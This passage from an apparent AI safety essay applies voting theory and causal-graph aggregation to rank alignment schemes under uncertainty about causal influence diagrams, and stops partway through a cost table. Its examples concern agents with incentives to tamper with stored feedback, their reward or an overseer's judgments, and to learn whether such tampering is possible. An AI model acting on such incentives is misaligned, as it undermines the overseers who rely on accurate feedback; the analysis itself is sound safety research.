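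*Moral Uncertainty* considers the same problem in a case where someone can divert a runaway train by flicking a switch. Diverting the train has the highest Borda score when it is listed as one option, but doing nothing wins when flicking the switch left and flicking it right are listed separately. The book's remedy is to give each option a size and split that size among its versions. An option's score is then the total size of the options ranked below it minus the total size of those ranked above it.

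This works for exact copies, but not for A′. If A, B and C each have a size of one-third, their scores are about 0.03, 0.07 and −0.10, so B wins. If A and A′ split A's third equally, B's score stays the same but A's rises to 0.20, because an option of size one-sixth is now always ranked below A. A overtakes B whenever A′ takes more than a tenth of A's share.

Critics also doubt that anyone can choose the sizes in a principled way. The philosopher Christian Tarsney argues that any natural choice would probably make the result depend on irrelevant facts about the situation. Gustafsson distinguishes between describing one option as two and acquiring a new option equivalent to an old one. In the second case there is no reason to reduce the original option's size, so a duplicate can still change the result.

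One could avoid the problem by scoring each scheme against every conceivable scheme, not just those on the list. *Moral Uncertainty* rejects this because nobody could work out the scores, and Gustafsson adds that a scheme with infinitely many options above and below it would score infinity minus infinity. A more practical version would fix a short list of reference schemes in advance and score every proposal against it. With A, B and C as the references, B would stay ahead of A however many variants people proposed. But the choice of references could decide the winner, as the choice of list does now.

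A voting rule could also keep Borda's pairwise comparisons but weight them unequally. Nehring shows that such a rule can be reliable with suitable weights, which depend on the rankings. For example, each comparison could be weighted by the probability that the opposing scheme is the safest. Comparisons against A′ would then have zero weight, since no hypothesis ranks it first.

### Removing a scheme

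Removing a scheme from the list can also change the winner. B won the Borda count when C was available, but if C turns out to be impossible to build, A beats B with 65% support. *Moral Uncertainty* acknowledges that its rule violates this kind of consistency, which requires the winner to stay the same when losing options are removed.

In a cycle, however, every rule has this problem. Whichever scheme a rule selects, another beats it in a direct comparison. If the analyst removes the third scheme, May's conditions require the selected scheme to lose. For example, Kemeny's rule selects A, but if B becomes unavailable, C beats A with 60% of the vote.

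The difference between the rules appears when there is no cycle. Suppose the analyst has 60% credence in A > B > C and 40% in B > C > A. Under majority voting, A beats both B and C with 60% support, and it still wins if the analyst removes either of them. The Borda scores are 1.2 for A, 1.4 for B and 0.4 for C, so B wins, but A wins if the analyst removes C. So majority voting is more stable than Borda exactly when it produces a winner without a tie-breaking procedure.

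In elections, a rule with this fault encourages voters to misreport their rankings. Hypotheses can't do that, as *Moral Uncertainty* points out for moral theories, but the people who submit schemes can act strategically. A developer who can't change any causal graph could still submit A′ alongside A. If submissions are open, an analyst who uses Borda would need to apply a rule for rejecting or combining variants before computing any scores.

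### When the evidence changes

The strongest argument for Borda comes from a 2016 article by William MacAskill, which forms most of a chapter of *Moral Uncertainty*. The argument relies on a condition called updating consistency. Suppose a hypothesis and the overall result both rank X above Y. If the analyst becomes more confident in that hypothesis and reduces all other credences in proportion, X should stay above Y.

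Borda always satisfies this condition. X's lead over Y is the credence-weighted average of its leads under the individual hypotheses. That average was already positive, and shifting weight towards a hypothesis where the lead is positive can't make it negative. The same reasoning covers any other rule that awards fixed points for each place, including plurality, although under plurality a hypothesis may give X and Y equal scores.

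Pairwise majority satisfies it too, since extra credence in a hypothesis that ranks X above Y only increases X's support against Y. The problem is in how majority rules pick a winner from a cycle. One of the simplest methods, Simpson–Kramer, chooses the scheme whose worst pairwise defeat is smallest. *Moral Uncertainty* tests this method on a case with four options, W, X, Y and Z.

| Ranking | Credence before | Credence after |
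|---|---|---|
| W > X > Y > Z | 31.25% | 25% |
| Z > W > X > Y | 18.75% | 15% |
| Z > W > Y > X | 18.75% | 15% |
| X > Y > Z > W | 25% | 20% |
| Y > Z > X > W | 6.25% | 25% |

Before the new evidence, Z's worst defeat is by 25 percentage points, to Y. W and X each lose a contest by 37.5 points and Y loses one by 50, so Z wins. The new evidence favours the last hypothesis, which ranks Z above X and X above W. This widens Z's defeat by Y to 40 points and narrows X's defeat by W to 10. X's worst defeat is now the smallest, so X wins. Evidence for a hypothesis that ranks Z above X has therefore changed the choice from Z to X. Under the Borda count, the same evidence moves Z from third place to first.

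Other methods share this fault. Ranked Pairs picks the same winners as this method, both before and after the change. Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that with four or more options, every rule that always selects the Condorcet winner when there is one, including Kemeny's, can fail in this way.

The condition is especially suitable for causal graphs because an analyst's credences should change whenever an experiment shows that an agent can or can't influence its overseer, whereas the number of voters in an election usually doesn't change during the count. If a rule violates the condition, evidence that a scheme is safer than its rival can cause the analyst to switch to the rival. An experiment about one arrow will usually raise the credence of several hypotheses at once. Under Borda, X still can't lose its lead over Y if all the hypotheses that gain credence rank X above Y and the others lose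 credence in proportion.

Even so, the argument is limited. With three schemes, Kemeny's rule satisfies updating consistency, so the condition is no reason to prefer Borda's choice of B to Kemeny's choice of A in the running example. With four or more, a rule that respects Condorcet winners can make the wrong switch only if there is no Condorcet winner either before or after the update, so an analyst whose majorities keep producing a Condorcet winner as evidence comes in can ignore the problem.

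### How much is second place worth?

Updating consistency allows any fixed scale of points, including plurality's, which gives nothing for second place. To single out Borda, *Moral Uncertainty* adds a condition called cancellation, under which all the options tie if the vote is evenly split between every pair. In 1974 Peyton Young proved that Borda is the only rule that awards fixed points by place and satisfies this condition.

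Cancellation is questionable. Suppose an analyst has 50% credence in A > B > C and 50% in C > B > A. Every pair is evenly split, so cancellation requires a three-way tie. But B is certainly not the worst, while A and C each have a 50% chance of being the worst. An analyst worried about choosing the most dangerous scheme could reasonably prefer B. The book's reply is that someone who is neutral about risk when they can measure value should also be neutral when they can only rank options. That won't persuade an analyst who has reasons to be cautious in both cases.

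In the running example, the winner depends on the scale. Suppose first place earns 1 point, second place s and third place 0. With credences of 40%, 35% and 25%, A scores 0.40 + 0.25s and B scores 0.35 + 0.40s. B beats A if s is greater than one-third, and C always scores below B. B therefore wins under Borda, which sets s to one-half, and under any scale that emphasizes avoiding last place. A wins only if most of the value lies in choosing the safest scheme.

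Tarsney objects that any such scale turns rankings into amounts. If a moral theory only ranks acts, it gives no basis for treating each step down the ranking as equally large. In *Impartial Ordinalism*, Nehring (2023) identifies a similar trade-off in voting generally. The Borda tradition treats places in a ranking as evidence of how strongly people prefer one option to another. The Condorcet tradition uses only the pattern of majorities, which is more reliable but may discard useful information.

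The running example happens to fit Borda's assumption because neighbouring schemes always differ by exactly one unsafe node, so a step down the ranking represents the same difference under every hypothesis. A′ takes up a place in the ranking without adding an unsafe node. Under H1, the gap between A and B therefore grows from one place to two, while their unsafe-node counts still differ by one. The reversal is due entirely to this extra place.

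Some economists have tried to justify Borda's use of places by relaxing independence of irrelevant alternatives. One relaxed version lets the comparison of two options depend on how many options lie between them in each ranking. Together with several other conditions, it leads to the Borda count. *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (2024) studies different rules that also satisfy a relaxed independence condition, so accepting the relaxation alone doesn't require accepting Borda.

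Tarsney proposes replacing Borda with a more cautious majority method, the uncovered set. One option covers another if it beats the other, beats everything the other beats, and is beaten only by options that also beat the other. The method discards every covered option and treats the rest as acceptable. A covers A′, so adding A′ to the running example still leaves A, B and C acceptable. In the four-option case, the new evidence changes the acceptable options from W, X and Z to W, Y and Z, which makes sense because the evidence favours a hypothesis that ranks Y first. The disadvantage is that the method often leaves several schemes to choose from, as in the running example, where it eliminates none of the original three.

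### A problem that Borda and majority share

The objection that Gustafsson raised to following the most credible theory over a series of choices applies to votes as well. We can translate one of the cases into unsafe nodes. An analyst gives 50% credence to each of two hypotheses, J and K, and has a fallback scheme, S, with two unsafe nodes under both. There are two possible alternatives to it:

- P has one unsafe node if J is true and seven if K is true.
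- Q has seven unsafe nodes if J is true and one if K is true.

The analyst will soon see evidence that raises the credence in either J or K to 60%. Engineers will also find that they can build only one of P and Q, with an equal chance of each. The analyst will then have to choose between that scheme and S.

With two schemes, any rule that meets May's conditions follows the hypothesis with 60%. If the evidence favours J, the analyst ranks P first, S second and Q third. If it favours K, the analyst reverses that order.

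Suppose J is true. There is a 60% chance that the evidence favours J, and the analyst then ends up with P or S, with an average of 1.5 unsafe nodes. There is a 40% chance that it favours K, and the analyst then ends up with S or Q, with an average of 4.5. The overall average is 0.6 × 1.5 + 0.4 × 4.5 = 2.7, and by symmetry it is the same if K is true. Always choosing S would give 2, so following the votes is worse in expectation under both hypotheses. The calculation does not involve comparing an unsafe node under J with one under K.

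This objection doesn't favour majority over Borda, because all these rules agree when there are two schemes. One solution is to vote on complete plans at the start and then follow the winner. In a simpler version of the case, Gustafsson finds that Borda would then choose the equivalent of always using S. Gustafsson rejects this solution because it makes today's choice depend on options that are no longer available, and because nothing makes the starting point special. An organization might find it less strange, since it could have practical reasons to commit to a policy early. Still, the case shows that a vote can go wrong even between two schemes, because it doesn't reflect that P is slightly better than S under one hypothesis and much worse under the other.

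### Schemes that a hypothesis leaves unranked

So far every hypothesis has ranked every scheme. An analyst who distrusts node counts might instead rank one scheme above another only if its unsafe nodes are a proper subset of the other's. This avoids deciding whether tampering with a log is as bad as changing someone's beliefs, but it leaves many pairs unranked. In the running example, the schemes have no unsafe nodes in common. Under H1, A has none, so it ranks above B and C. Under H2 and H3, every scheme has at least one, so no pair is ranked.

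If each vote counts only the hypotheses that rank the two schemes being compared, A beats B and C by 40% to nothing. A also has the highest Borda score, since it has two wins under H1 and no losses under the others. Yet 60% of the credence is in hypotheses under which A has three unsafe nodes. An analyst could require more than half of the total credence for a win, but then no scheme would beat another.

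Gaps can also arise because an analyst hasn't finished a diagram. Suppose H3's diagram for B is missing, so that H3 ranks C above A but doesn't rank B. With the same credences as before, the best ranking under Kemeny's rule is now B > C > A, which scores 1.70, compared with 1.55 for A > B > C. B moves into first place because the missing diagram would have ranked it last. *Voting with Incomplete Preferences* (Endriss, 2019) treats each ballot as a set of pairwise comparisons and lets a voter's influence depend on how many comparisons the ballot contains. If we triple the weight of H3's one remaining comparison, so that H3 has as much total influence as a hypothesis with three, B's lead grows from 0.15 to 0.65. Neither weighting makes up for the missing information about B.

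A 2024 proposal recommends approval voting for moral theories that can't compare some options, on the grounds that an extended version of Borda fails in such cases. In approval voting, each ballot marks each option as approved or not, and the option with the most approval wins. For causal graphs, the result depends on what approval means. If a hypothesis approves every scheme that it doesn't rank below another, a scheme would benefit from being hard to analyse. The missing diagram again helps B, which gets 60% approval to A's 40% and C's 25%.

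Counting a scheme as approved only when its diagram meets a stated standard is safer, because a missing diagram then doesn't count as approval. This is the same as the earlier method of ranking schemes by their chance of meeting a standard, so the result again depends on which standard the analyst chooses.

Another difficulty arises if some hypotheses provide amounts and others only rankings. In *Vive la Différence?*, Tarsney considers three ways to combine them: adding structure to the simpler assessments, discarding structure from the richer ones, or combining similar assessments first and then combining the results. Tarsney tentatively prefers the last as the least bad.

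*Moral Uncertainty* shows how combining hypotheses in stages can violate updating consistency. Suppose one hypothesis, with a credence of 4/9, only ranks A > B > C. A second, with 2/9, gives A, B and C values of 20, 10 and 0. A third, with 3/9, gives them values of 0, 10 and 20. The first stage combines the two hypotheses that provide amounts into the ranking C > B > A, with a joint credence of 5/9, so C wins. But if the second hypothesis is rejected and the other two credences are rescaled, the first hypothesis has 4/7 and A wins. A had lost because the first stage counted the second hypothesis's credence in favour of C, even though that hypothesis ranks A best.

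### What each rule assumes

If exactly one of the listed hypotheses is true, each rule has a clear statistical aim, which makes its assumptions easier to compare.

| Rule | What it makes as large as possible | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise majority | The chance of ordering each pair correctly, taken separately | The size of a difference doesn't matter |
| Plurality | The chance of choosing the safest scheme | Second place is no better than last |
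| Borda | The average number of listed schemes that the chosen one is safer than | Every step in every ranking is equally large |
| Kemeny | The average number of pairs that a complete ranking orders correctly | Every wrongly ordered pair is equally serious |

Kemeny's rule minimizes the expected number of pairwise disagreements. Procaccia and Shah, in *Optimal Aggregation of Uncertain Preferences*, use the same aim for voters who are unsure of their own rankings, and an analyst with credences in several graphs is in a similar position. In the running example, the ranking A > B > C orders 1.8 of the three pairs correctly on average. Minimizing disagreements is sensible for a published list. For a funder who will choose one scheme, the order of the lower schemes is irrelevant, and it matters more whether a near-best scheme is almost as good as the best.

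The choice of rule often makes no difference. When one hypothesis has more than half the credence and its ranking contains no ties, pairwise majority, plurality and Kemeny's rule all select its safest scheme. Borda may select a different one, as the example with 60% and 40% showed. But a Condorcet winner has more than 50% support against every other scheme, so its Borda score is always above average and it can never come last.

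When majority preferences form a cycle, a very small change in credence can determine whether the rules agree. In the running example, A scores one point more than B under H1 and H3 and two points fewer under H2, so B leads the Borda count only if H2 has more than one-third of the credence. The analyst gives it 35%. Lowering that to 33% and giving the difference to H1 would put A first under Borda, plurality and Kemeny's rule, so A and B are too close to separate with these figures.

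## Is it better to merge the graphs first and rank once?

An analyst could also combine the hypotheses into one graph and rank the schemes once, instead of ranking them under each hypothesis and combining the rankings. The simplest way to build the combined graph is to keep each disputed arrow that appears in enough of the hypotheses.

Merging has two advantages over voting. With one graph, every scheme has a single unsafe-node count, so the ranking can't contain a cycle. Each count also depends only on that scheme's own diagram, so proposing the inferior variant A′ can't reverse the order of A and B the way it did under the Borda count. Arrow's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers methods that use only the rankings, and merging uses the causal arrows that produced them.

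### How much support should an arrow need?

In the running example, H2 and H3 include e1, and only H3 includes e2. The merged graph depends on how many hypotheses must include an arrow for the merge to keep it.

| Arrows to keep | e1 | e2 | Merged graph | Ranking, safest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those in every hypothesis | no | no | H1 | A > B > C |
| Those in most hypotheses | yes | no | H2 | B > C > A |
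| Those in at least one hypothesis | yes | yes | H3 | C > A > B |

The hypotheses are the same in every row, but each scheme wins once. Weighting the hypotheses by credence doesn't remove the problem. If H1, H2 and H3 have credences of 40%, 35% and 25%, then e1 has 60% support and e2 has 25%. A wins if the threshold is above 60%, C wins if it is 25% or lower, and B wins in between. If the analyst includes H4 and gives all four hypotheses equal weight, each arrow has exactly half the support. Requiring more than half then drops both arrows and A wins, while requiring at least half keeps both and C wins.

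It is hard to merge the graphs without some threshold. Endriss and Grandi show that a rule must set a fixed quota for each arrow if it decides every arrow separately, treats all voters alike, and never drops an arrow because more voters include it. The quotas can differ between arrows, but this only gives the analyst more freedom. A quota of all three hypotheses for e1 and only one for e2 produces H4, which the example left out as implausible.

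The analyst could derive the threshold from how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose leaving out a real arrow is four times as bad as including a false one. Keeping an arrow is then better in expectation whenever its probability is above 20%, so with the credences above the analyst keeps both arrows and chooses C. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50% and B wins. But the harm from a mistake about one arrow depends on the other arrows. Wrongly including e2 changes the winner from B to C if e1 is real, but doesn't change the winner if e1 is not real, because A comes first under both H1 and H4.

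A better argument for keeping every arrow applies only when the hypotheses are nested. Since an extra arrow never lowers a count, the merged graph then gives each scheme its highest count under any hypothesis. Choosing C therefore limits the worst case.

### When the merged graph contradicts the hypotheses

Suppose the agent makes a decision D, its utility is U, and X is a variable it should leave alone. One graph contains only the arrow D → X, a second contains only X → U, and a third contains both. By the path test, the agent can have an incentive to control X only in the third graph. Yet each arrow appears in two of the three graphs, so the majority graph contains the path D → X → U and allows for the incentive.

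This is an example of the discursive dilemma, in which a majority accepts each premise of an argument but a majority rejects its conclusion. The conflict gets worse as paths get longer. If a path has seven arrows, each with an independent 90% chance of being real, every arrow passes an 85% threshold, but the whole path has only a 48% chance of existing.

Merging can also lose a danger that appears in every hypothesis. *Aggregating Causal Judgments* (Bradley, Dietrich and List, 2014) describes a group of experts who all agree that one variable affects another, but disagree about what lies between them. No link has more than a few supporters, so a majority rule can return a graph with no links. The paper doesn't propose a solution.

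Merging can therefore overturn a unanimous ranking of alignment schemes. Suppose there are three hypotheses and two new schemes, L and R. L has one unsafe node under every hypothesis. In R, the agent might tamper with its reward by one of three routes, each passing through two unsafe nodes, and each hypothesis includes the first arrow of a different route. R therefore has two unsafe nodes under every hypothesis, so L ranks as safer under all three. But each disputed arrow appears in only one of the three hypotheses, so the majority graph drops them all. R's count falls to 0 and it ranks first, which is wrong if any of the three hypotheses is true.

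Keeping every arrow can cause the opposite mistake. If L had three unsafe nodes under every hypothesis, R would rank as safer under all three. But the merged graph would contain all three routes, so R would have six unsafe nodes and rank last. Pairwise majority, Borda and Kemeny's rule never overturn a unanimous ranking.

Nested hypotheses avoid the problem, because a uniform threshold always returns one of the original graphs. For other lists, an analyst could use the representative-voter rules that Endriss and Grandi describe, which require the result to be one of the voters' graphs. One such rule chooses the hypothesis closest to the majority graph. This would preserve a unanimous ranking, but after the choice the analyst would again be following a single hypothesis and ignoring the others.

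Deciding arrow by arrow also discards information about which arrows occur together. Compare two analysts:

- The first gives 50% credence to H1, with neither arrow, and 50% to H3, with both.
- The second gives 50% to H2, with only e1, and 50% to H4, with only e2.

Each arrow has 50% support from both analysts, so they get the same merged graph at any given threshold. But the first analyst is certain that A is safer than B, while the second thinks A and B are equally likely to be the safer one. The merged graph is always H1 or H3, and the second analyst has ruled out both.

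### Merging graphs into a loop

Another problem arises when the hypotheses disagree about the direction of causation. Suppose three acyclic graphs contain the paths X → Y → Z, Y → Z → X, and Z → X → Y. Two of the three include X → Y, two include Y → Z, and two include Z → X, so the majority graph contains a cycle. Majority voting over rankings can produce a Condorcet cycle in the same way.

In an example from Bradley and colleagues, an aid agency asks three experts about crop yields, famine and political conflict. The first thinks poor yields cause famine, which causes conflict. The second thinks famine causes conflict, which reduces yields. The third thinks conflict reduces yields, which causes famine. Each link has majority support, but together the links form a loop that no expert believes in. The path test doesn't apply to such a graph, because a causal influence diagram can't contain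 loops.

A high enough threshold prevents loops. Every acyclic graph lacks at least one arrow of any possible loop, so the arrows in a three-arrow loop can't average more than two-thirds of the votes. With m variables, no loop can survive if each arrow needs more than (m − 1)/m of the votes. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Causal Discovery via Directed Acyclic Graph Aggregation*, prove the same for graphs with unequal weights.

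With ten variables, this protection requires each arrow to have more than 90% support, which means unanimity if there are ten or fewer equally weighted hypotheses. In the running example, a threshold that high would drop both disputed arrows and make A the winner, even though e1 and e2 couldn't have formed a loop.

Analysts of alignment schemes can usually prevent loops more easily by agreeing on the order in which the variables occur. Bradley and colleagues point out that if everyone also accepts that causes come before effects, no threshold, however low, can produce a loop. Alignment diagrams often have separate nodes for each time step, as in the diagram of reward modelling. An overseer's standards might affect an agent's behaviour, which then affects the overseer's standards, but this becomes a chain once the earlier and later standards have separate nodes. Ordering the variables doesn't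 resolve the discursive dilemma, which arises even though D, X and U are already in order.

Bradley and colleagues give a second condition, called unidimensional alignment. It must be possible to line up the voters so that, for each arrow, everyone who includes it is on one side of everyone who doesn't. If the number of voters is odd, the majority graph is then the middle voter's graph, so it has no loop. Nested hypotheses always meet this condition. H1, H2 and H3 meet it, so merging them by majority returns H2 even though their rankings of the schemes form a cycle.

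### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Bradley and colleagues also prove an impossibility theorem for merging causal graphs directly. With three or more variables, no unbiased rule without a dictator can accept every possible list of acyclic graphs and always return an acyclic graph. A rule is unbiased if its decision on each arrow depends only on which voters include that arrow, and if it treats presence and absence symmetrically, so that the decision would reverse if every voter reversed their judgment on the arrow.

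A supermajority threshold avoids the theorem by giving up this symmetry. That is a small loss for an AI safety analyst, who probably doesn't consider a missed danger and a false alarm equally bad. The analyst could also let the decision about one arrow depend on the others, for example by voting on the arrows in a fixed order and rejecting any that would complete a loop. But in the example above, the path that remains would then depend on which arrow comes last, so whoever sets the order can choose the path.

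The theorem matters less when the list of hypotheses is fixed, for the same reason that Arrow's theorem does. It matters more to an organization that asks experts to draw their own graphs and needs a rule that works for any graphs they draw.

Endriss and Grandi's general theorems show why merging causal graphs is nevertheless easier than merging rankings. They consider rules that decide each arrow separately, keep every arrow that all voters include, and add none that no voter includes. They then ask what happens if the merged graph must keep some property that all the original graphs have. Three features of such a property cause trouble:

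- Including one arrow can force the inclusion of another. A coalition that can secure one arrow can then secure every arrow.
- Including two arrows can force the inclusion of a third. If two coalitions can each secure any arrow, the voters who belong to both can do so on their own.
- At least one of two arrows must be present. However the voters divide, one side or the other must be able to secure any arrow.

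If the property has the first two features, the rule must be an oligarchy, which keeps exactly the arrows that every voter in some fixed group includes. If the property has all three, that group is a single voter, a dictator.

Arrow's theorem is the case where the graphs are rankings, which have all three features. The first two follow from transitivity, since arrows from A to B and from B to C require one from A to C. The third follows from completeness, since any two schemes must have an arrow between them in at least one direction.

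Acyclicity has none of these features. Removing an arrow from an acyclic graph never creates a loop, so acyclicity can't force any arrow to be present. This is why unanimity and high-threshold rules can merge causal graphs without giving any one voter special power.

Merging judgments about indirect influence instead of arrows, to preserve paths whose steps differ between hypotheses, runs into the same difficulty. Indirect influence is transitive, so an arrow-by-arrow rule must be an oligarchy. In the discursive dilemma, for instance, D influences X in most of the graphs and X influences U in most of them, but in most of them D does not influence U. Keeping only unanimous judgments is coherent but doesn't help with scheme R. The agent's action affects its reward under every hypothesis, but none of the six unsafe nodes in between is affected under every hypothesis, so R's count is still 0.

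### Merging probabilities

The analyst could ignore the arrows and average the experts' probabilities. Bradley and colleagues explain that a weighted average is the only method under which the combined probability of an event depends solely on the experts' probabilities for that event and is zero if they all give zero.

Averaging can make two arrows dependent even when every expert considers them independent. Suppose two experts agree that arrows e1 and e2 are independent, but one gives each arrow an 80% chance of being real and the other gives each 20%. The first expert then gives both arrows a 64% chance of being real and the second gives them 4%, for an average of 34%. But the average probability of each arrow alone is 50%, so independence would require a 25% chance of both. Bradley and colleagues show that equal averaging preserves independence between two events only if the experts agree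 on the probability of at least one of them.

Whether this is a fault depends on how the analyst uses the result. If one of the experts is right, learning that e1 is real supports the first expert and so makes e2 more likely. The correlation accurately represents the analyst's uncertainty. But it isn't a causal effect, and an analyst who infers causal structure from the averaged probabilities may draw a connection that both experts reject.

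Bradley and colleagues therefore recommend two stages. The group first agrees on a graph, then averages the probabilities for each variable given its direct causes. In one version of their famine example, which has four two-valued variables, each expert then has to supply 9 probabilities instead of 15. The agency can also give a climatologist more weight on rainfall and a political scientist more weight on conflict. However, the first stage still needs a rule for merging graphs, and experts who reject the agreed graph have to supply probabilities for causal relations they think are wrong.

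### Where merging works well

Merging works best when there are data to test the graphs against. Wu and colleagues propose weighting each candidate graph by how well it predicts data not used to fit it. They prove that if the weight concentrates on graphs matching the true one as the data grow, any threshold between 0 and 1 will eventually give the correct arrows.

In their simulations with 100 variables, 250 observations and randomly placed arrows, the merged graph differed from the true one by only 0.7 arrows on average, whether the threshold was 50%, 80% or 99%. The threshold hardly mattered because one of the nine candidate methods had received about 98% of the weight. An analyst comparing schemes for AI systems that don't exist yet has no such observations, so the choice of threshold still matters.

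Merging also works when the graphs describe different parts of the same system. In *Combining Experts' Causal Judgments*, Alrajeh, Chockler and Halpern (2020) merge two models only if they are compatible, which roughly means that for each variable they share, one model has at least as much information about its causes as the other and doesn't contradict it. The merged model takes its description of each variable from the more detailed model. They prove that the merged model has no loops, and that one variable influences another in it exactly when it does in an original model containing both.

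This would be useful if one analyst had studied how a scheme stores feedback and another had studied how its overseer forms judgments. It doesn't help with H1 and H2, which are incompatible by design. Both contain the agent's action and the stored feedback, but only one includes an effect of the action on the feedback. For incompatible models, Alrajeh and colleagues assign probabilities to the reasonable ways of combining the experts' views, then calculate how likely each intervention is to work.

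### One diagram with a node for the hypothesis

A third option is to draw a larger diagram that contains the disagreement. In an appendix, *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) explains how to represent an unknown relationship between variables by adding a node, Θ, whose value determines how the relationship works. The modeller gives each possible value of Θ a prior probability and draws no arrow from Θ to the agent's decision, so the agent can't observe Θ directly. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova, 2025) describes a similar method in Bayesian games, where uncertainty about the game is represented as uncertainty about the players' types, such as whether an attacker has protection against retaliation.

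The appendix covers only unknown probabilities, but one can extend the idea to unknown arrows. The analyst draws both e1 and e2 and lets Θ take the values H1, H2 and H3. If Θ is H1, the stored feedback doesn't depend on the agent's action, as if e1 weren't there.

The path test, however, ignores what the values of Θ do. It finds both arrows in the diagram and gives A, B and C counts of 3, 4 and 2, the same as H3. Θ adds nothing to the counts because the agent can't influence it. So C wins, as it does when the analyst keeps every arrow, even if the prior gives H1 a 99% chance.

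Adding the prior to the calculation makes a difference only if the analyst considers how large each incentive is, not just whether it exists. Even if there is only a 1% chance that the agent's action can reach the stored feedback, influencing the feedback will normally change the agent's expected reward slightly, so the incentive counts as present.

The larger diagram can reveal an incentive to find out whether a disputed arrow is real, which the separate graphs can't. Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an observation incentive on a variable if seeing it before making a decision would increase the agent's expected utility. Suppose an agent loses 1 point of reward by trying to tamper with stored feedback, and gains 10 points if e1 is real. If it gives e1 a 5% chance, it expects to gain only 0.5 points, so it doesn't try. If it could check first, it would tamper whenever e1 was real.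 Everitt and colleagues' graphical test for observation incentives shows that the diagrams of A and B permit an incentive to learn the value of Θ. The diagram of C doesn't, because neither disputed arrow affects C.

In the appendix, Θ represents the agent's uncertainty, but the hypotheses in the running example represent the analyst's. A capable agent may already have discovered whether it can reach its feedback, in which case the analyst should add an arrow from Θ to the decision.

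Everitt and colleagues warn that influence diagrams are not ideal when the outcome of one node determines the structure of the rest, and suggest decision trees as a more flexible but less compact alternative. They also note that when the structure is uncertain, the incentive analysis is simple enough to repeat on several possible graphs. An analyst who does this gets a separate ranking for each graph and still has to decide how to combine them.

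## Can amounts of harm replace votes?

Under H3, scheme B has four unsafe nodes, A has three and C has two. The ballot for H3 records only the order, C > A > B, and most voting rules use only these orders and the credences. Amartya Sen argued that Arrow's theorem holds largely because it excludes information like the node counts.

A ranking doesn't show how much better one option is than the next, or allow comparisons between voters, such as whether a policy leaves one person better off than another. As Okasha explains, Sen therefore let each voter assign a number to every option, and restated Arrow's conditions for rules that combine the numbers. For alignment schemes, each number would be the harm expected from a scheme if a given hypothesis is true.

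### Which numbers escape Arrow's theorem

Whether the numbers help depends on what they mean. One way to specify this is to say which changes to the numbers would preserve their information. For example, converting Celsius to Fahrenheit changes the unit and the zero point but preserves the information about temperature.

| What the numbers convey | Changes that make no difference | Can a rule meet Arrow's other conditions? |
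|---|---|---|
| Order only | Any that keep the order, separately for each hypothesis | No |
| Differences, with no common unit | A new unit and zero for each hypothesis | No |
| Ratios, with no common unit | A new unit for each hypothesis | Only if no number can be negative |
| Levels and differences on a common scale | The same new unit and zero for every hypothesis | Yes |
| Exact amounts | None | Yes |

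The running example shows why measuring harm doesn't help if each hypothesis has its own unit. Each scheme's counts add up to 6 across the three hypotheses, so with equal credences all the schemes tie. Doubling the numbers under H1 puts A first, doubling them under H2 puts B first, and doubling them under H3 puts C first. If nothing fixes one unit relative to another, none of these results is more correct than the others.

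A cleverer rule can't avoid the problem. Independence requires the rule to compare A and B using only their own numbers. Changing the unit and zero can turn any two different numbers into any other two in the same order, such as 0 and 1 into 3 and 50. The rule can therefore use only the order, so Arrow's theorem applies again.

The exception in the third row comes from a theorem by Kai-yuen Tsui and John Weymark. If harm has a true zero, percentage changes are comparable even when units are not, and a rule can multiply the numbers instead of adding them. In the running example, the products are 0 for A, 4 for B and 8 for C. A wins only because it is harmless under H1, and it would still win if H2 and H3 implied that A would be a disaster, so a cautious analyst would not want this rule.

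### Do the amounts exist?

Okasha used Sen's idea to explain how scientists can choose between theories despite Arrow's theorem. Some kinds of statistics measure a theory's simplicity exactly, by counting its adjustable parameters. Bayesian inference also uses amounts, multiplying a theory's prior probability by the probability that the theory gives to the evidence. Suppose two theories have priors of 0.6 and 0.4, and the evidence has a probability of 0.2 under the first and 0.25 under the second. The products are 0.12 and 0.10, so the first theory leads. If the evidence instead has a probability of 0.5 under the second theory, that theory's product is 0.20 and it leads, although the first theory still ranks higher on prior probability and the second still ranks higher on the probability of the evidence.

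In *Theory Choice and Social Choice: Okasha versus Sen*, Jacob Stegenga (2015) objected that scientists seldom have such numbers. In the 1940s, biologists debated whether genes consisted of protein or DNA, and neither theory had parameters to count. Some criteria, such as fruitfulness, may only give a ranking. If one criterion gives amounts and another gives only a ranking, Stegenga argued, the non-arbitrary way to compare them is to reduce the amounts to a ranking too.

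In his reply, Okasha disputed some of the technical claims but saw little real disagreement, since he had argued only that the escape works in some cases. The escape also has a drawback. Once the numbers are comparable, many rules satisfy Arrow's conditions, which brings back Kuhn's problem of having no way to choose one.

The requirement that amounts be comparable is easier to meet for causal graphs than for simplicity and accuracy, or for the welfare of different people. A corrupted log under H1 and a corrupted log under H3 are the same kind of event in two worlds that one analyst considers possible, so the analyst can compare them by imagining a choice. Someone who is indifferent between a certain corrupted log under H1 and a one-in-ten chance of one under H3 considers a corrupted log ten times as bad under H3. A regulator acting for the public would still have to weigh harm to different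 people, so calculating each amount could still require comparing their welfare.

Measuring harm is the weak point, because the path test doesn't measure how strong an incentive is. Even if it did so precisely, the analyst would learn what the agent gains, but would still need to know what people lose and how likely the agent is to act.

Data on how variables move together may not supply the missing numbers. Everitt and colleagues give pairs of influence diagrams that imply identical probabilities whatever policy the agent follows, but only one diagram in each pair represents the incentives correctly. To learn how strong an incentive is, researchers would need evidence about the effects of changing a variable directly.

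### What the cost figure decides

Suppose we nevertheless treat each unsafe node as one unit of harm. With credences of 40%, 35% and 25%, the expected counts are:

- A: 0 × 0.40 + 3 × 0.35 + 3 × 0.25 = 1.80
- B: 1 × 0.40 + 1 × 0.35 + 4 × 0.25 = 1.75
- C: 2 × 0.40 + 2 × 0.35 + 2 × 0.25 = 2.00

B is best, as it was under the Borda count, whose assumption of equal steps happens to hold in this example. But as with a merged graph, the ranking can't contain a cycle, and adding the inferior variant A′ doesn't lift A above B.

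Now suppose unsafe nodes are worse under H3. There the agent can alter the stored feedback and change how the overseer judges it, so mistakes might be much harder to notice and reverse. The table shows what happens as the harm of an unsafe node under H3 rises, while the harm of one under H1 or H2 stays at 1.

| Cost of a node under H3 | A | B | C | Best scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.80 | 1.75 | 2.00 | B |
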